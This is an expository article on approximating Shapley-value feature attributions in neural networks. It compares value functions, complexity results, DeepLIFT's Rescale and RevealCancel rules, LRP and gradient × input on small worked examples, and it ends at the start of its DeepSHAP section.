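# DeepSHAP and Gradient-Based Approximations of Shapley Values in Neural Networks

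## What is a Shapley value of a neural network's prediction?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number that represents its share in the output. The features might be income and existing debt in a model that scores loan applications, or pixels or patches of pixels in an image classifier. The Shapley value is one rule for choosing these numbers. It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group can divide what they earn together, and it is the only rule that meets a certain short list of fairness conditions. Computing it directly for a neural network with $n$ features takes $2^n$ evaluations of the network, so faster methods approximate it. These include DeepSHAP, which passes credit backwards through the network layer by layer, and integrated gradients, which averages the network's gradient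 along a line between two inputs.

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space splits into regions and the output is a linear function of the features within each region.

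The gradient of the network at an input is the list of partial derivatives of the output, one per feature. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone moves slightly. A backward pass, also used in training, applies the chain rule from the output to the inputs and yields all $n$ derivatives with roughly as much computation as a few evaluations of the network. The gradient describes only small changes around the input, whereas a Shapley value compares outputs at inputs that may be far apart. For example, a ReLU unit with a negative input has slope zero at that point, even if a larger change in the features would switch it on.

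### The formula

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce the idea with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ employees (the players) and $v(S)$ for the profit when only the group $S$ turns up. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{S \not\ni i} p(S)\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big], \qquad p(S) = \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}.$$

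The sum runs over every group $S$ that leaves out employee $i$, and the term in brackets is the extra profit that $i$ brings to the group. The weight $p(S)$ is the probability that $i$ joins exactly this group when the employees arrive one at a time in random order. Of the $n!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ have the members of $S$ arriving before $i$ and everyone else after. The Shapley value is therefore the average profit that $i$ adds on arrival, taken over all possible orders.

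Within any one order the additions telescope: they start at $v(\emptyset)$, end at $v(N)$ and sum to the difference. Their averages must do the same,

$$\sum_i \phi_i(v) = v(N) - v(\emptyset),$$

a property known as efficiency. (Other names for it in this literature are completeness, local accuracy and summation-to-delta.) Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, list three further conditions. A player who never adds anything gets zero, players who always add the same amount get the same share, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four.

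### Turning a network into a game

Shapley values are defined for games in which any player can be absent, but a neural network needs a number for every input, and its weights don't determine what it should output when a feature is missing. Someone has to choose a value function, the rule that assigns an output $v(S)$ to each subset $S$ of features. The four conditions don't settle which rule to use. The main criticism in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) is that the uniqueness theorem holds only once $v$ is fixed, and different choices of $v$ give very different attributions for the same prediction.

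The simplest choice takes one reference input, the baseline $x'$, and uses its values for whatever is absent. If $x$ is the explained input, the input whose prediction is under examination, then

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{\bar S}),$$

where the right-hand side is the network's output on a hybrid input that agrees with $x$ on the features in $S$ and with $x'$ on the rest. The result is the baseline Shapley value, and efficiency becomes $\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$.

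Two small networks with features $a$ and $b$ show how Shapley values work. Both use the baseline $(0,0)$. Example 1 is a single unit, $f = \text{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$, with explained input $(1,1)$. Example 2 is $f = \min(a, b)$, which a network can compute as $a - \text{ReLU}(a - b)$, with explained input $(3,1)$. With two features, each example has four hybrid inputs to evaluate.

| Features present | Example 1: $\text{ReLU}(2a+b-1)$ | Example 2: $\min(a,b)$ |
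|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ only | 1 | 0 |
| $b$ only | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 2 | 1 |

In Example 1, if $a$ arrives first, it adds 1 and $b$ then adds 1. If $b$ arrives first, it adds nothing and $a$ then adds 2. The averages are 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$. The bias of $-1$ reduces the contribution of whichever feature arrives first by 1. Each feature arrives first half the time, so each loses an average of 0.5 from its weight, which is 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$.

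In Example 2, neither feature raises the minimum alone, and whichever is added second raises it by 1. Each feature therefore has a Shapley value of 0.5, although $a$ is three times as far from its baseline as $b$.

The weakness of a baseline value is that it depends on the choice of baseline. Chen, Covert and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which one feature records a person's sex. With an all-zeros baseline and men coded as 0, that feature gets an attribution of 0 for a male subject. If men are coded as 1 in an otherwise equivalent model, the attribution for the same man is $-10$. The two models make the same predictions, but the zero in the baseline stands for a man in the first and a woman in the second.

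### Averaging over many baselines

A common remedy is to replace the single baseline with a background set $D$, usually a sample of the training data, and to average the output over it:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x' \in D} f(x_S;\, x'_{\bar S}).$$

This value function gives the marginal Shapley value, which many papers call interventional. The absent features take their values from real data points, whether or not those values fit the values of the present features.

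Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, rest their method on a simple identity about this quantity. The Shapley formula is linear in $v$, and the marginal $v$ is an average of baseline value functions, so the average can move outside the formula:

$$\phi_i(f, x, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x' \in D} \phi_i(f, x, x').$$

The marginal Shapley value equals the mean of the baseline Shapley values over the background set. Any procedure that handles one baseline can therefore handle a background set by running on each baseline and averaging the results. If the procedure is exact for each baseline, the average is exact too. Averaging also preserves efficiency, so the attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus the mean output on the background set.

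Averaging the attributions over several baselines generally gives a different result from computing attributions against the average baseline. Suppose the background set in Example 1 contains two points, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The baseline $(0,0)$ gives attributions $(1.5, 0.5)$, and the baseline $(1,1)$, which is the explained input itself, gives $(0,0)$. The marginal Shapley values are their average, $(0.75, 0.25)$. The average baseline, $(0.5, 0.5)$, instead gives $(1, 0.5)$, which sums to 1.5 rather than the correct 1. The two methods agree for a linear model, as Chen, Lundberg and Lee point out, but a ReLU network is generally not linear between the explained input and its baselines.

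The background set still has to be chosen, and the choice changes what the Shapley values explain. Chen, Lundberg and Lee used DeepSHAP to explain a network's prediction of fifteen-year mortality for a 74-year-old man. Compared with the general population, his age and sex accounted for much of the attribution. Compared with other older men, sex no longer contributed, age contributed less, and physical activity became much more important. Both results are legitimate, because each explains why his prediction differs from those for the group he is compared with.

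### The conditional alternative

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the name SHAP, defined the value function differently, as a conditional expectation:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z) \mid z_S = x_S\big].$$

The conditional expectation averages over the values that the absent features take among data points that share the present features' values. If height is present and weight is absent, it averages over plausible weights for someone of that height. Lundberg and Lee replaced this with the marginal expectation by assuming that the features are independent, and then with a single evaluation of the model, with the absent features set to their means, by also assuming that the model is linear. The conditional and marginal expectations are equal when the features are independent, but real features seldom are, and the two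 can then lead to different conclusions about which features matter at all.

Merrick and Taly illustrate the disagreement with a toy hiring model that uses only sex, recommending every man and no woman. The data also record whether an applicant is a good lifter. Nine in ten applicants are men, and every good lifter is a man. For a man who lifts well, the model outputs 1, and its average output is 0.9, so the Shapley values of the two features must sum to 0.1. The marginal value function assigns all of this to sex. Under the conditional value function, knowing that the applicant lifts well implies that he is a man, which raises the expected output to 1. Whichever feature is added first is therefore credited with the full 0.1, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.05. A model that discriminates purely by sex then appears to rely equally on lifting.

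Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect on real data. They fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients, and the fitted model used only three of the ten features. Conditional values estimated from the training data still gave the seven unused features nonzero attributions, while baseline values gave them zero. Estimating conditional values from data can also give every feature an equal share. This happens when each of the patient's measurements is unique in the data, as can easily happen with continuous quantities, because fixing any one of them leaves only that patient to average over.

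Marginal values depend on the network's output for combinations of features that may never occur, such as a tall adult's height with a small child's weight. Conditional values avoid such combinations, and they can also expose a model that tracks a protected trait through correlated features. Chen, Covert and colleagues accept marginal values for describing the function a model computes and conditional values for describing the information it draws on. They class DeepSHAP as an estimator of marginal values, so its accuracy has to be judged against marginal or baseline values.

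### What exact values cost

Computing a baseline Shapley value from the formula requires running the network on all $2^n$ hybrid inputs, and using a background set multiplies the number of runs by the size of the set. With 20 features, each baseline requires about a million runs. With a $28 \times 28$ image where each pixel is a feature, each baseline requires about $10^{236}$.

Linear models and decision trees have algorithms that avoid this enumeration, but there is strong evidence that neural networks in general do not. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck et al., 2020) proves that computing Shapley values is #P-hard for networks with sigmoid units, and even for logistic regression, when the features are independent. (#P is the class of solution-counting problems, the hardest of which are at least as hard as NP-complete problems.) The proof relies on efficiency. Because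 the attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus the model's expected output, a fast algorithm for the attributions would also give the expected output quickly. For logistic regression, computing that expectation is already #P-hard, because it encodes the number of ways to split a list of integers into two halves with equal sums. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) extends #P-hardness to binarized networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, with a single hidden layer.

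The argument from efficiency does not show that Shapley values are hard to compute with a single baseline, because the reference output then takes only one evaluation. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, proved hardness for that case separately, using weighted voting. Deciding whether a voter's ballot can ever change the result is co-NP-complete, and they built sigmoid networks that simulate such a vote. The ballot can change the result exactly when the matching feature's baseline Shapley value exceeds a known threshold. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore compute these values for all sigmoid networks unless P equals co-NP, and the same construction shows that the problem is co-NP-hard for recurrent ReLU networks.

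These are worst-case theorems, and particular networks can be easier. The algorithm in *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) divides the feature subsets into groups, computes guaranteed bounds on the network's output within each group, and splits the groups further until the bounds on the Shapley values meet. If the network is linear across a group, the algorithm doesn't need to evaluate its subsets individually. On networks for tabular data, enumeration ran out of GPU memory above $2^{20}$ subsets, while the algorithm reached exact values at $2^{25}$ in a median of 316 seconds, but not at $2^{27}$. It also finished in 34 seconds on a handwritten digit cut into an $8 \times 8$ grid of patches, which has $2^{64}$ subsets, because the output was constant over many of them.

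Beyond that range, reference values are usually estimated by sampling. Shapley sampling adds features in random orders and averages how much each feature changes the network's output when it is added. KernelSHAP draws random subsets of features and fits a weighted linear regression to the network's outputs on them. The weights are chosen so that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if every subset were included.

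Shapley sampling is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over repeated runs. One walk through an order of the features takes $n + 1$ evaluations and yields a contribution for every feature. Drawing a fresh baseline for each walk makes the result an unbiased estimate of the marginal value. However, the estimates converge slowly, since halving the typical error takes four times as many orders. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) reports that accurate estimates can require thousands of masked inputs per explanation. KernelSHAP can also be slow. On a network trained on a mushroom dataset, Boetius and colleagues ran it 100 times at the largest sample size that fitted in memory. This took 346 seconds and did not match the accuracy their exact algorithm reached in 25 seconds. A single run was much quicker but gave no indication of its error. When a long sampling run is used in place of the exact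 values to evaluate a fast method, the measured distance between the two includes the run's remaining sampling error.

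## How does DeepLIFT divide credit, and how do LRP and gradient × input compare?

Sampling methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, and may run it thousands of times. Gradient × input, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also use the network's weights and internal values, and they compute an attribution for every feature in one backward pass. They differ from each other mainly in how they pass credit through nonlinear units, and this step is also where they depart from Shapley values.

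### Gradient × input

Gradient × input multiplies each partial derivative at the explained input by the feature's value or, more generally, by its difference from a baseline:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a linear model to explain why gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the input. The model predicts a person's capital in ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. Someone deciding where to put the next dollar needs the gradient, which is about ten times larger for the second investment. Someone with \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second may want to know where the predicted \$115,000 comes from. Gradient × input attributes \$105,000 of it to the first investment and \$10,000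 to the second.

Gradient × input fails when the slope at the explained input differs from the slope between the baseline and that input. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates this with a small network that computes $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as the sum of the inputs rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $(1,1)$ both derivatives are zero, so gradient × input gives both features zero, although together they raised the output from 0 to 1. Resetting one feature at a time to zero also changes nothing, because the other is enough to keep the output at 1. The baseline Shapley values are 0.5 each, because whichever feature is changed from 0 to 1 first raises the output by 1.

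Gradient × input also fails at thresholds. The unit $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$ outputs almost nothing when $x$ is just above 10, but its slope there is already 1. Gradient × input therefore jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10 as $x$ crosses the threshold. This attribution exceeds the unit's output by 10 because it leaves out the bias of $-10$.

### Differences from a baseline

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) to avoid both failures by using finite changes instead of infinitesimal ones. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) presented an earlier version. The method runs the network on the baseline and on the explained input, and records the value of every unit both times. If a unit has value $t'$ on the baseline and $t$ on the explained input, its difference is $\Delta t = t - t'$.

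DeepLIFT then divides $\Delta t$ among the units or features $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that feed into $t$. The contributions $C_{x_i t}$ must satisfy

$$\sum_i C_{x_i t} = \Delta t,$$

which is efficiency under the name summation-to-delta. The multiplier is the contribution per unit of difference,

$$m_{x_i t} = \frac{C_{x_i t}}{\Delta x_i}.$$

A DeepLIFT multiplier is like a partial derivative, but measured over the whole distance from the baseline. Each type of operation has its own rule for setting multipliers.

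The linear rule applies to weighted sums. If $z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, then $\Delta z = \sum_i w_i \Delta x_i$, so $x_i$ contributes $w_i \Delta x_i$ and its multiplier is $w_i$. The bias cancels out of the difference, so it receives no credit.

The Rescale rule covers a nonlinear function of one input, $y = \sigma(z)$. Because $z$ is the only input, it must account for all of $\Delta y$, and its multiplier is

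$$m_{zy} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z}.$$

This is the slope of the straight line between the two recorded points. When $\Delta z$ is close to zero, the division becomes unstable, so DeepLIFT uses the ordinary derivative instead.

A chain rule then links the layers. If the features $x_i$ feed hidden units $y_j$, which feed an output $t$, then

$$m_{x_i t} = \sum_j m_{x_i y_j}\, m_{y_j t}.$$

A single backward pass can apply this rule from the output to the features, just as it does for gradients. The rule also preserves summation-to-delta:

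$$\sum_i m_{x_i t}\,\Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{y_j t} \sum_i m_{x_i y_j}\,\Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{y_j t}\,\Delta y_j = \Delta t.$$

The shares therefore add up to the correct total however many layers the network has, but the individual shares may not be Shapley values, because Shapley values don't generally follow a chain rule.

In the saturated network, the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to $-1$ and its output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore $(-1)/(-2) = 0.5$, whereas the derivative is 0, and each feature receives its exact Shapley value of 0.5. In the threshold example with $x = 10 + \varepsilon$ and baseline 0, the multiplier is $\varepsilon/(10+\varepsilon)$ and the contribution is $\varepsilon$, which equals the output.

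Example 2 from the previous section, $\min(a,b)$, is harder for the Rescale rule. The network computes $z = a - b$, then $y = \text{ReLU}(z)$, then $f = a - y$. The explained input is $(3,1)$, the baseline is $(0,0)$, and the exact Shapley values are 0.5 each.

- With gradient × input, the ReLU is on and has slope 1. The derivative for $a$ is $1 - 1 = 0$ and the derivative for $b$ is 1, so the attributions are $(0, 1)$.
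- With Rescale, $\Delta z = 2$ and $\Delta y = 2$, so the multiplier is also 1. Feature $a$ contributes 3 directly and $-3$ through the ReLU, which sum to 0. Feature $b$ contributes 1 through the ReLU. The attributions are again $(0, 1)$.

The smaller feature gets all the credit, although neither feature can raise the minimum alone. The attribution also jumps between nearby inputs. Rescale gives all the credit to $b$ at $(1.01, 1)$ and to $a$ at $(1, 1.01)$, although the output is the same. Shrikumar and colleagues present continuity as an advantage of using differences, and using differences does remove the jump in the threshold example. But here the baseline puts the ReLU exactly at its kink, so the multiplier switches from 1 to 0 as $z$ goes from positive to negative.

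The attributions also depend on which output is explained. For a classifier that ends in a sigmoid, which converts its input $y$ into a probability, Shrikumar and colleagues advise explaining $y$ rather than the probability. Suppose $y = x_1 + x_2$ with a zero baseline, and the probability is explained instead. The input $(50, 0)$ gives $x_1$ an attribution of about 0.5. The input $(100, 100)$ doubles $x_1$ but gives it only about 0.25, because the two features now share the same total rise in probability. For a softmax, which converts a list of class scores into probabilities, they explain the score of one class and subtract each feature's mean contribution over all classes from its contribution to that score. Adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between class scores matter.

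### Separating positive and negative inputs

In Example 2, Rescale overlooks the fact that $b$ can only reduce the ReLU's output after $a$ has raised it. The RevealCancel rule accounts for this by splitting a unit's input into the sum of its positive contributions, $\Delta z^+$, and the sum of its negative contributions, $\Delta z^-$. It treats these sums as two players and averages over their two orders of arrival:

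$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(z' + \Delta z^+) - \sigma(z')\big] + \tfrac12\big[\sigma(z' + \Delta z^- + \Delta z^+) - \sigma(z' + \Delta z^-)\big],$$

$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(z' + \Delta z^-) - \sigma(z')\big] + \tfrac12\big[\sigma(z' + \Delta z^+ + \Delta z^-) - \sigma(z' + \Delta z^+)\big].$$

Each player then has its own multiplier, $\Delta y^+/\Delta z^+$ or $\Delta y^-/\Delta z^-$, which applies to every input in its group.

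In Example 2, $\Delta z^+ = 3$ comes from $a$ and $\Delta z^- = -1$ comes from $b$. If the positive part is added first, it raises the ReLU's output by 3, and the negative part then lowers it by 1. If the negative part is added first, the output stays at zero, and the positive part then raises it by 2. Averaging over the two orders gives $\Delta y^+ = 2.5$ and $\Delta y^- = -0.5$. Since $f = a - y$, feature $a$ receives $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$ and feature $b$ receives $0 - (-0.5) = 0.5$. Both match the exact Shapley values, and for nonnegative inputs the rule always gives each feature half of the minimum.

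In a deeper network, DeepLIFT separately tracks the positive and negative parts of each hidden unit's difference. The two parts can cancel, leaving the unit with a difference of zero. A multiplier of zero would satisfy summation-to-delta in that case, but it would pass no credit through the unit to the features that feed into it. The linear rule instead assigns half of the weight to the positive side of the next unit and half to the negative side.

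Shrikumar and colleagues do not recommend using RevealCancel in every layer. They tested the rules on simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters with inserted motifs, short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. They trained a network to detect whether a sequence contained the GATA1 motif, the TAL1 motif or both. The "both" output resembles the minimum in Example 2, because neither motif is enough alone. For that output, gradient × input and Rescale sometimes gave a clear TAL1 motif a total score of zero or less, even in sequences that contained both motifs. RevealCancel never did, but using it in every layer made the scores noisier than using Rescale in the two convolutional layers and RevealCancel only in the final, fully connected layer.

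The noise comes from units that stay off. Take the unit $\text{ReLU}(z - 1)$ with a baseline of $z' = 0$ and two inputs that contribute $+3$ and $-2.5$. The unit outputs 0 on both the baseline and the explained input, so Rescale assigns nothing to either input. RevealCancel assigns $+1$ and $-1$, because the positive input would switch the unit on if it were added first. With only two inputs, these are the unit's exact Shapley values, so Rescale is the less accurate approximation here. A user may still prefer Rescale because it hides the input to a motif detector that does not fire, which may be only noise.

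### Rescale and RevealCancel as partitions

Chen, Lundberg and Lee place the two rules in one family by defining a $k$-partition approximation to the Shapley values of the inputs to a single unit, a nonlinear function of a weighted sum. The approximation divides the inputs into $k$ groups, computes the exact Shapley value of each group as if it were one player, and shares that value among the group's members in proportion to their weighted differences $w_i \Delta x_i$.

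Rescale is the 1-partition, which treats all inputs as a single player. That player must receive all of $\Delta y$, which Rescale then divides among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. RevealCancel is the 2-partition that separates positive from negative contributions. Its accuracy depends on whether the important interactions are between the two groups. In Example 2 each group has one member, so RevealCancel requires no approximation within groups.

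Example 1, $\text{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$ at $(1,1)$, shows what happens when all contributions have the same sign. The unit's input rises from $-1$ to 2, its output rises from 0 to 2, and the multiplier is $2/3$. Rescale gives $(4/3, 2/3)$. RevealCancel gives the same result because its negative group is empty. The exact Shapley values are $(1.5, 0.5)$. The bias of $-1$ lowers the output at $(1,1)$ from 3 to 2. Proportional sharing subtracts twice as much of this loss from $a$'s credit as from $b$'s, whereas the Shapley value subtracts the same amount from each.

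A finer partition would reduce this error. Splitting $a$ and $b$ into separate groups makes Example 1 exact, and in general one group per input gives the exact Shapley values of the unit. However, the number of evaluations again grows exponentially, since $k$ groups require $2^k$ evaluations of the unit. RevealCancel needs 4 evaluations per unit, ten groups would need 1,024, and 100 inputs in separate groups would need about $10^{30}$. Chen, Lundberg and Lee also suggest dividing the contributions at a threshold other than zero, which changes the groups without adding evaluations.

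### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP is older than DeepLIFT and does not ask the user for a baseline. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the output $f(x)$ itself, call it the relevance of the output unit, and pass it back so that every layer has the same total:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

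They point out that conservation alone is a weak requirement. One could divide the output of a linear classifier in proportion to the absolute size of each term. The total would be right, but every feature would appear to support the decision, including those that count against it. Their basic rule therefore keeps the signs. If unit $i$ has value $a_i$ and feeds unit $k$ with weight $w_{ik}$, it receives

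$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\, R_k,$$

and its relevance $R_i$ is the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds.

In Example 2 the output is 1, the sum of $3$ from $a$ and $-2$ from the ReLU, so $a$ receives 3 directly and the ReLU receives $-2$. The ReLU's input is also a sum, $3 - 1 = 2$, so $a$ receives $\tfrac{3}{2} \times (-2) = -3$ through the ReLU and $b$ receives $\tfrac{-1}{2} \times (-2) = 1$. The totals for $a$ and $b$ are $(0, 1)$, the same as for gradient × input and Rescale.

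The basic rule is unstable when the denominator is zero or close to zero, so the $\varepsilon$-rule adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ with the same sign as the sum. The version that Ancona and colleagues analyze also includes the unit's bias in the denominator, so the bias absorbs some of the relevance. In Example 1, the basic rule without a bias term gives $(4/3, 2/3)$, like Rescale. The version with the bias gives $(2, 1)$, like gradient × input, and assigns the remaining $-1$ to the bias.

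Another variant, the $\alpha\beta$-rule, handles positive and negative contributions separately, as RevealCancel does, but weights them by constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that the user fixes in advance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ it becomes deep Taylor decomposition, and inputs with negative contributions receive no relevance. In Example 2 the ReLU contributes negatively to the output, so no relevance reaches $b$ through it and the result is $(1, 0)$. This result is as far from the Shapley values as $(0, 1)$ is, but in the opposite direction. Users often combine the rules. For instance, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies the $\varepsilon$-rule to the fully connected layer of an image classifier and the $\alpha\beta$-rule to its convolutional layers.

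### One formula with different slopes

Ancona and colleagues proved that gradient × input, LRP with the $\varepsilon$-rule and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule are all versions of one calculation. The ordinary derivative of a network's output with respect to a feature is a sum over all paths from the feature to the output. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it and the slopes $\sigma'(z)$ of the nonlinear units it passes through. Replacing $\sigma'(z)$ with another function $g(z)$ gives a modified derivative,

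$$\frac{\partial^g f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{\text{paths}} \Big(\prod w\Big)\Big(\prod g(z)\Big),$$

and multiplying it by the feature's value or difference gives the attribution. The table shows the slope that each method uses and its results on the two examples with a zero baseline.

| Method | Slope $g$ at each nonlinear unit | Multiplied by | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | $\sigma'(z)$ | $x_i$ | $(2, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
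| LRP, $\varepsilon$-rule with bias | $\sigma(z)/z$ | $x_i$ | $(2, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | $(\sigma(z) - \sigma(z'))/(z - z')$ | $x_i - x'_i$ | $(4/3, 2/3)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| Exact Shapley value | none | none | $(1.5, 0.5)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ |

This form also makes LRP and Rescale easier to implement, because deep-learning libraries already compute derivatives by the chain rule and a programmer only has to override the derivative of each nonlinear function.

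The slopes determine when the methods agree. For a ReLU, $\sigma(z)/z$ is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, the same as the derivative. The $\varepsilon$-rule therefore equals gradient × input in any network whose only nonlinear units are ReLUs, if $\varepsilon$ is negligible. The $\varepsilon$-rule equals Rescale with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and its nonlinear functions satisfy $\sigma(0) = 0$, as ReLU and tanh do. A zero input then leaves every unit at zero, so Rescale's slope reduces to $\sigma(z)/z$. All three methods therefore agree in a ReLU network without biases, as on Example 2. Trained networks usually have biases, and Rescale can then differ from the other two, as it does on Example 1.

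LRP becomes unreliable for functions that do not pass through zero. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 when its input is near 0, so at $z = 0.01$ the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. In networks with sigmoid units, Ancona and colleagues found that the $\varepsilon$-rule concentrated the attributions on a few features and did not give meaningful results.

The common form of DeepLIFT assumes that a network consists of weighted sums and functions of one input. Some recurrent networks also multiply units together, which breaks its summation-to-delta property if the product keeps its ordinary derivative. Ancona and colleagues give the example $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_2)$. At $(2, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the output rises from 0 to 1. The Rescale slopes are 0.5 and 1, and both derivatives of the product are 1, so each feature receives an attribution of 1. The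 attributions sum to 2, twice the change in the output.

All of these differences come from the slopes the methods use at nonlinear units, so they disappear for linear models. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, state that gradient × input, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and resetting one feature at a time all give exact Shapley values for a linear model with a zero baseline. In such a model, adding feature $i$ changes the output by $w_i x_i$ whichever features are already present, so the average over orders is also $w_i x_i$.

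The earlier paper by Ancona and colleagues proves a kind of converse. It tests whether the attributions of every subset of features sum to the drop in output when those features are set to zero. The methods in the table that use gradients or modified gradients meet this condition for subsets of every size only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. On a very shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods agreed, and their sums tracked the changes in output almost perfectly for nearly every subset size. Agreement between the methods is therefore some evidence that a model is nearly linear on the task, but it doesn't prove that the attributions are right, since three methods agree on the wrong answer in Example 2.

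### Taylor terms and interactions

Later papers compare the methods by how they divide the joint effects of several features. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) rewrote seven attribution methods in terms of a Taylor series, and *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) extended this to fourteen. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) then connected the series to game theory.

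A Taylor series around the baseline writes the change in a smooth function as a sum of terms, each a constant times a product of powers of the feature differences, such as $(\Delta a)^2 \Delta b$. A term that contains one feature is that feature's independent effect. A term that contains several is an interaction, and it vanishes if any of them is at its baseline value. Deng and colleagues proved that the terms containing exactly the features in a set $S$ add up to the Harsanyi dividend of $S$, the part of the output that appears only when all of those features are present together:

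$$H(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, v(T).$$

The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of $S$. In Example 2 the dividends of $a$ alone and $b$ alone are 0, and the dividend of the pair is 1, so each feature receives half. Gradient × input, LRP and Rescale give the whole joint effect to $b$.

For a single smooth unit, Deng and colleagues showed that Rescale divides each interaction term in proportion to the exponents. Suppose a unit cubes the sum of two inputs, $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, with a zero baseline. Its output is

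$$(p+q)^3 = p^3 + 3p^2q + 3pq^2 + q^3 = 8 + 12 + 6 + 1 = 27.$$

Rescale gives $p$ two thirds of the 12 and one third of the 6, bringing its total to 18 and leaving 9 for $q$. The Shapley value splits both interaction terms equally, giving 17 to $p$ and 10 to $q$. If the unit squared its input instead, the only interaction term would be $2pq$, with equal exponents, and the two methods would agree. So for a single smooth unit with two inputs, Rescale's error starts at the third-order terms. RevealCancel splits each interaction between positive and negative inputs equally between the two groups, then uses the exponents to divide each half within its group.

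Deng and colleagues describe gradient × input and the $\varepsilon$-rule as keeping only the first-order terms of a Taylor series and dropping all interactions. This description is approximate, because their series uses derivatives at the baseline, whereas gradient × input uses the derivative at the explained input, and the two can differ a lot in a nonlinear network. The description is exact if the series is expanded around the explained input, as in their preliminary version. A ReLU also has no Taylor series at its kink, so Deng and colleagues suggest using softplus, a smooth substitute, as a guide to how ReLU networks behave.

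They also tested their formulas on a network with sigmoid units trained to classify handwritten digits. Using only first- and second-order terms, the formulas matched the actual attributions to within 3 percent. However, the baseline was a slightly perturbed copy of the input, and low-order terms dominate over such short distances. They left out DeepLIFT and LRP, whose formulas (apart from the one for the $\varepsilon$-rule) describe how credit passes through one layer rather than a whole network.

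Deng and colleagues propose three requirements for a faithful attribution. It should leave almost none of the series unexplained, assign no part of an effect to features that aren't involved in it, and divide each effect completely. Gradient × input and the $\varepsilon$-rule fail the first requirement. The $\alpha\beta$-rule fails the second because it can credit positive inputs with interactions among negative ones. Rescale and RevealCancel meet all three. These requirements are weaker than the conditions that define the Shapley value because they don't specify how the members of an interaction should share it. For example, Rescale meets them on the cubic unit but gives 18 and 9, while the Shapley values are 17 and 10.

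## What does DeepSHAP add to DeepLIFT?

DeepSHAP keeps DeepLIFT's backward pass but derives each multiplier from a Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee proposed it in 2017 because they considered DeepLIFT's rules intuitive but heuristic, and wanted to replace them with Shapley values wherever a part of the network is simple enough to compute them exactly. For most layers, the Shapley values give the same multipliers as DeepLIFT's linear and Rescale rules. DeepSHAP differs in its treatment of max pooling, its choice of baseline and, in later versions, the kinds of model it can explain.

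### Solving the network piece by piece

Suppose features $x_i$ feed components $g_j$ with outputs $h_j$, and these feed a last component that produces $f$. Primes mark values on the baseline. DeepSHAP computes the Shapley values of each component's own inputs, as if that component were the whole model, and divides them by the input differences to get multipliers:

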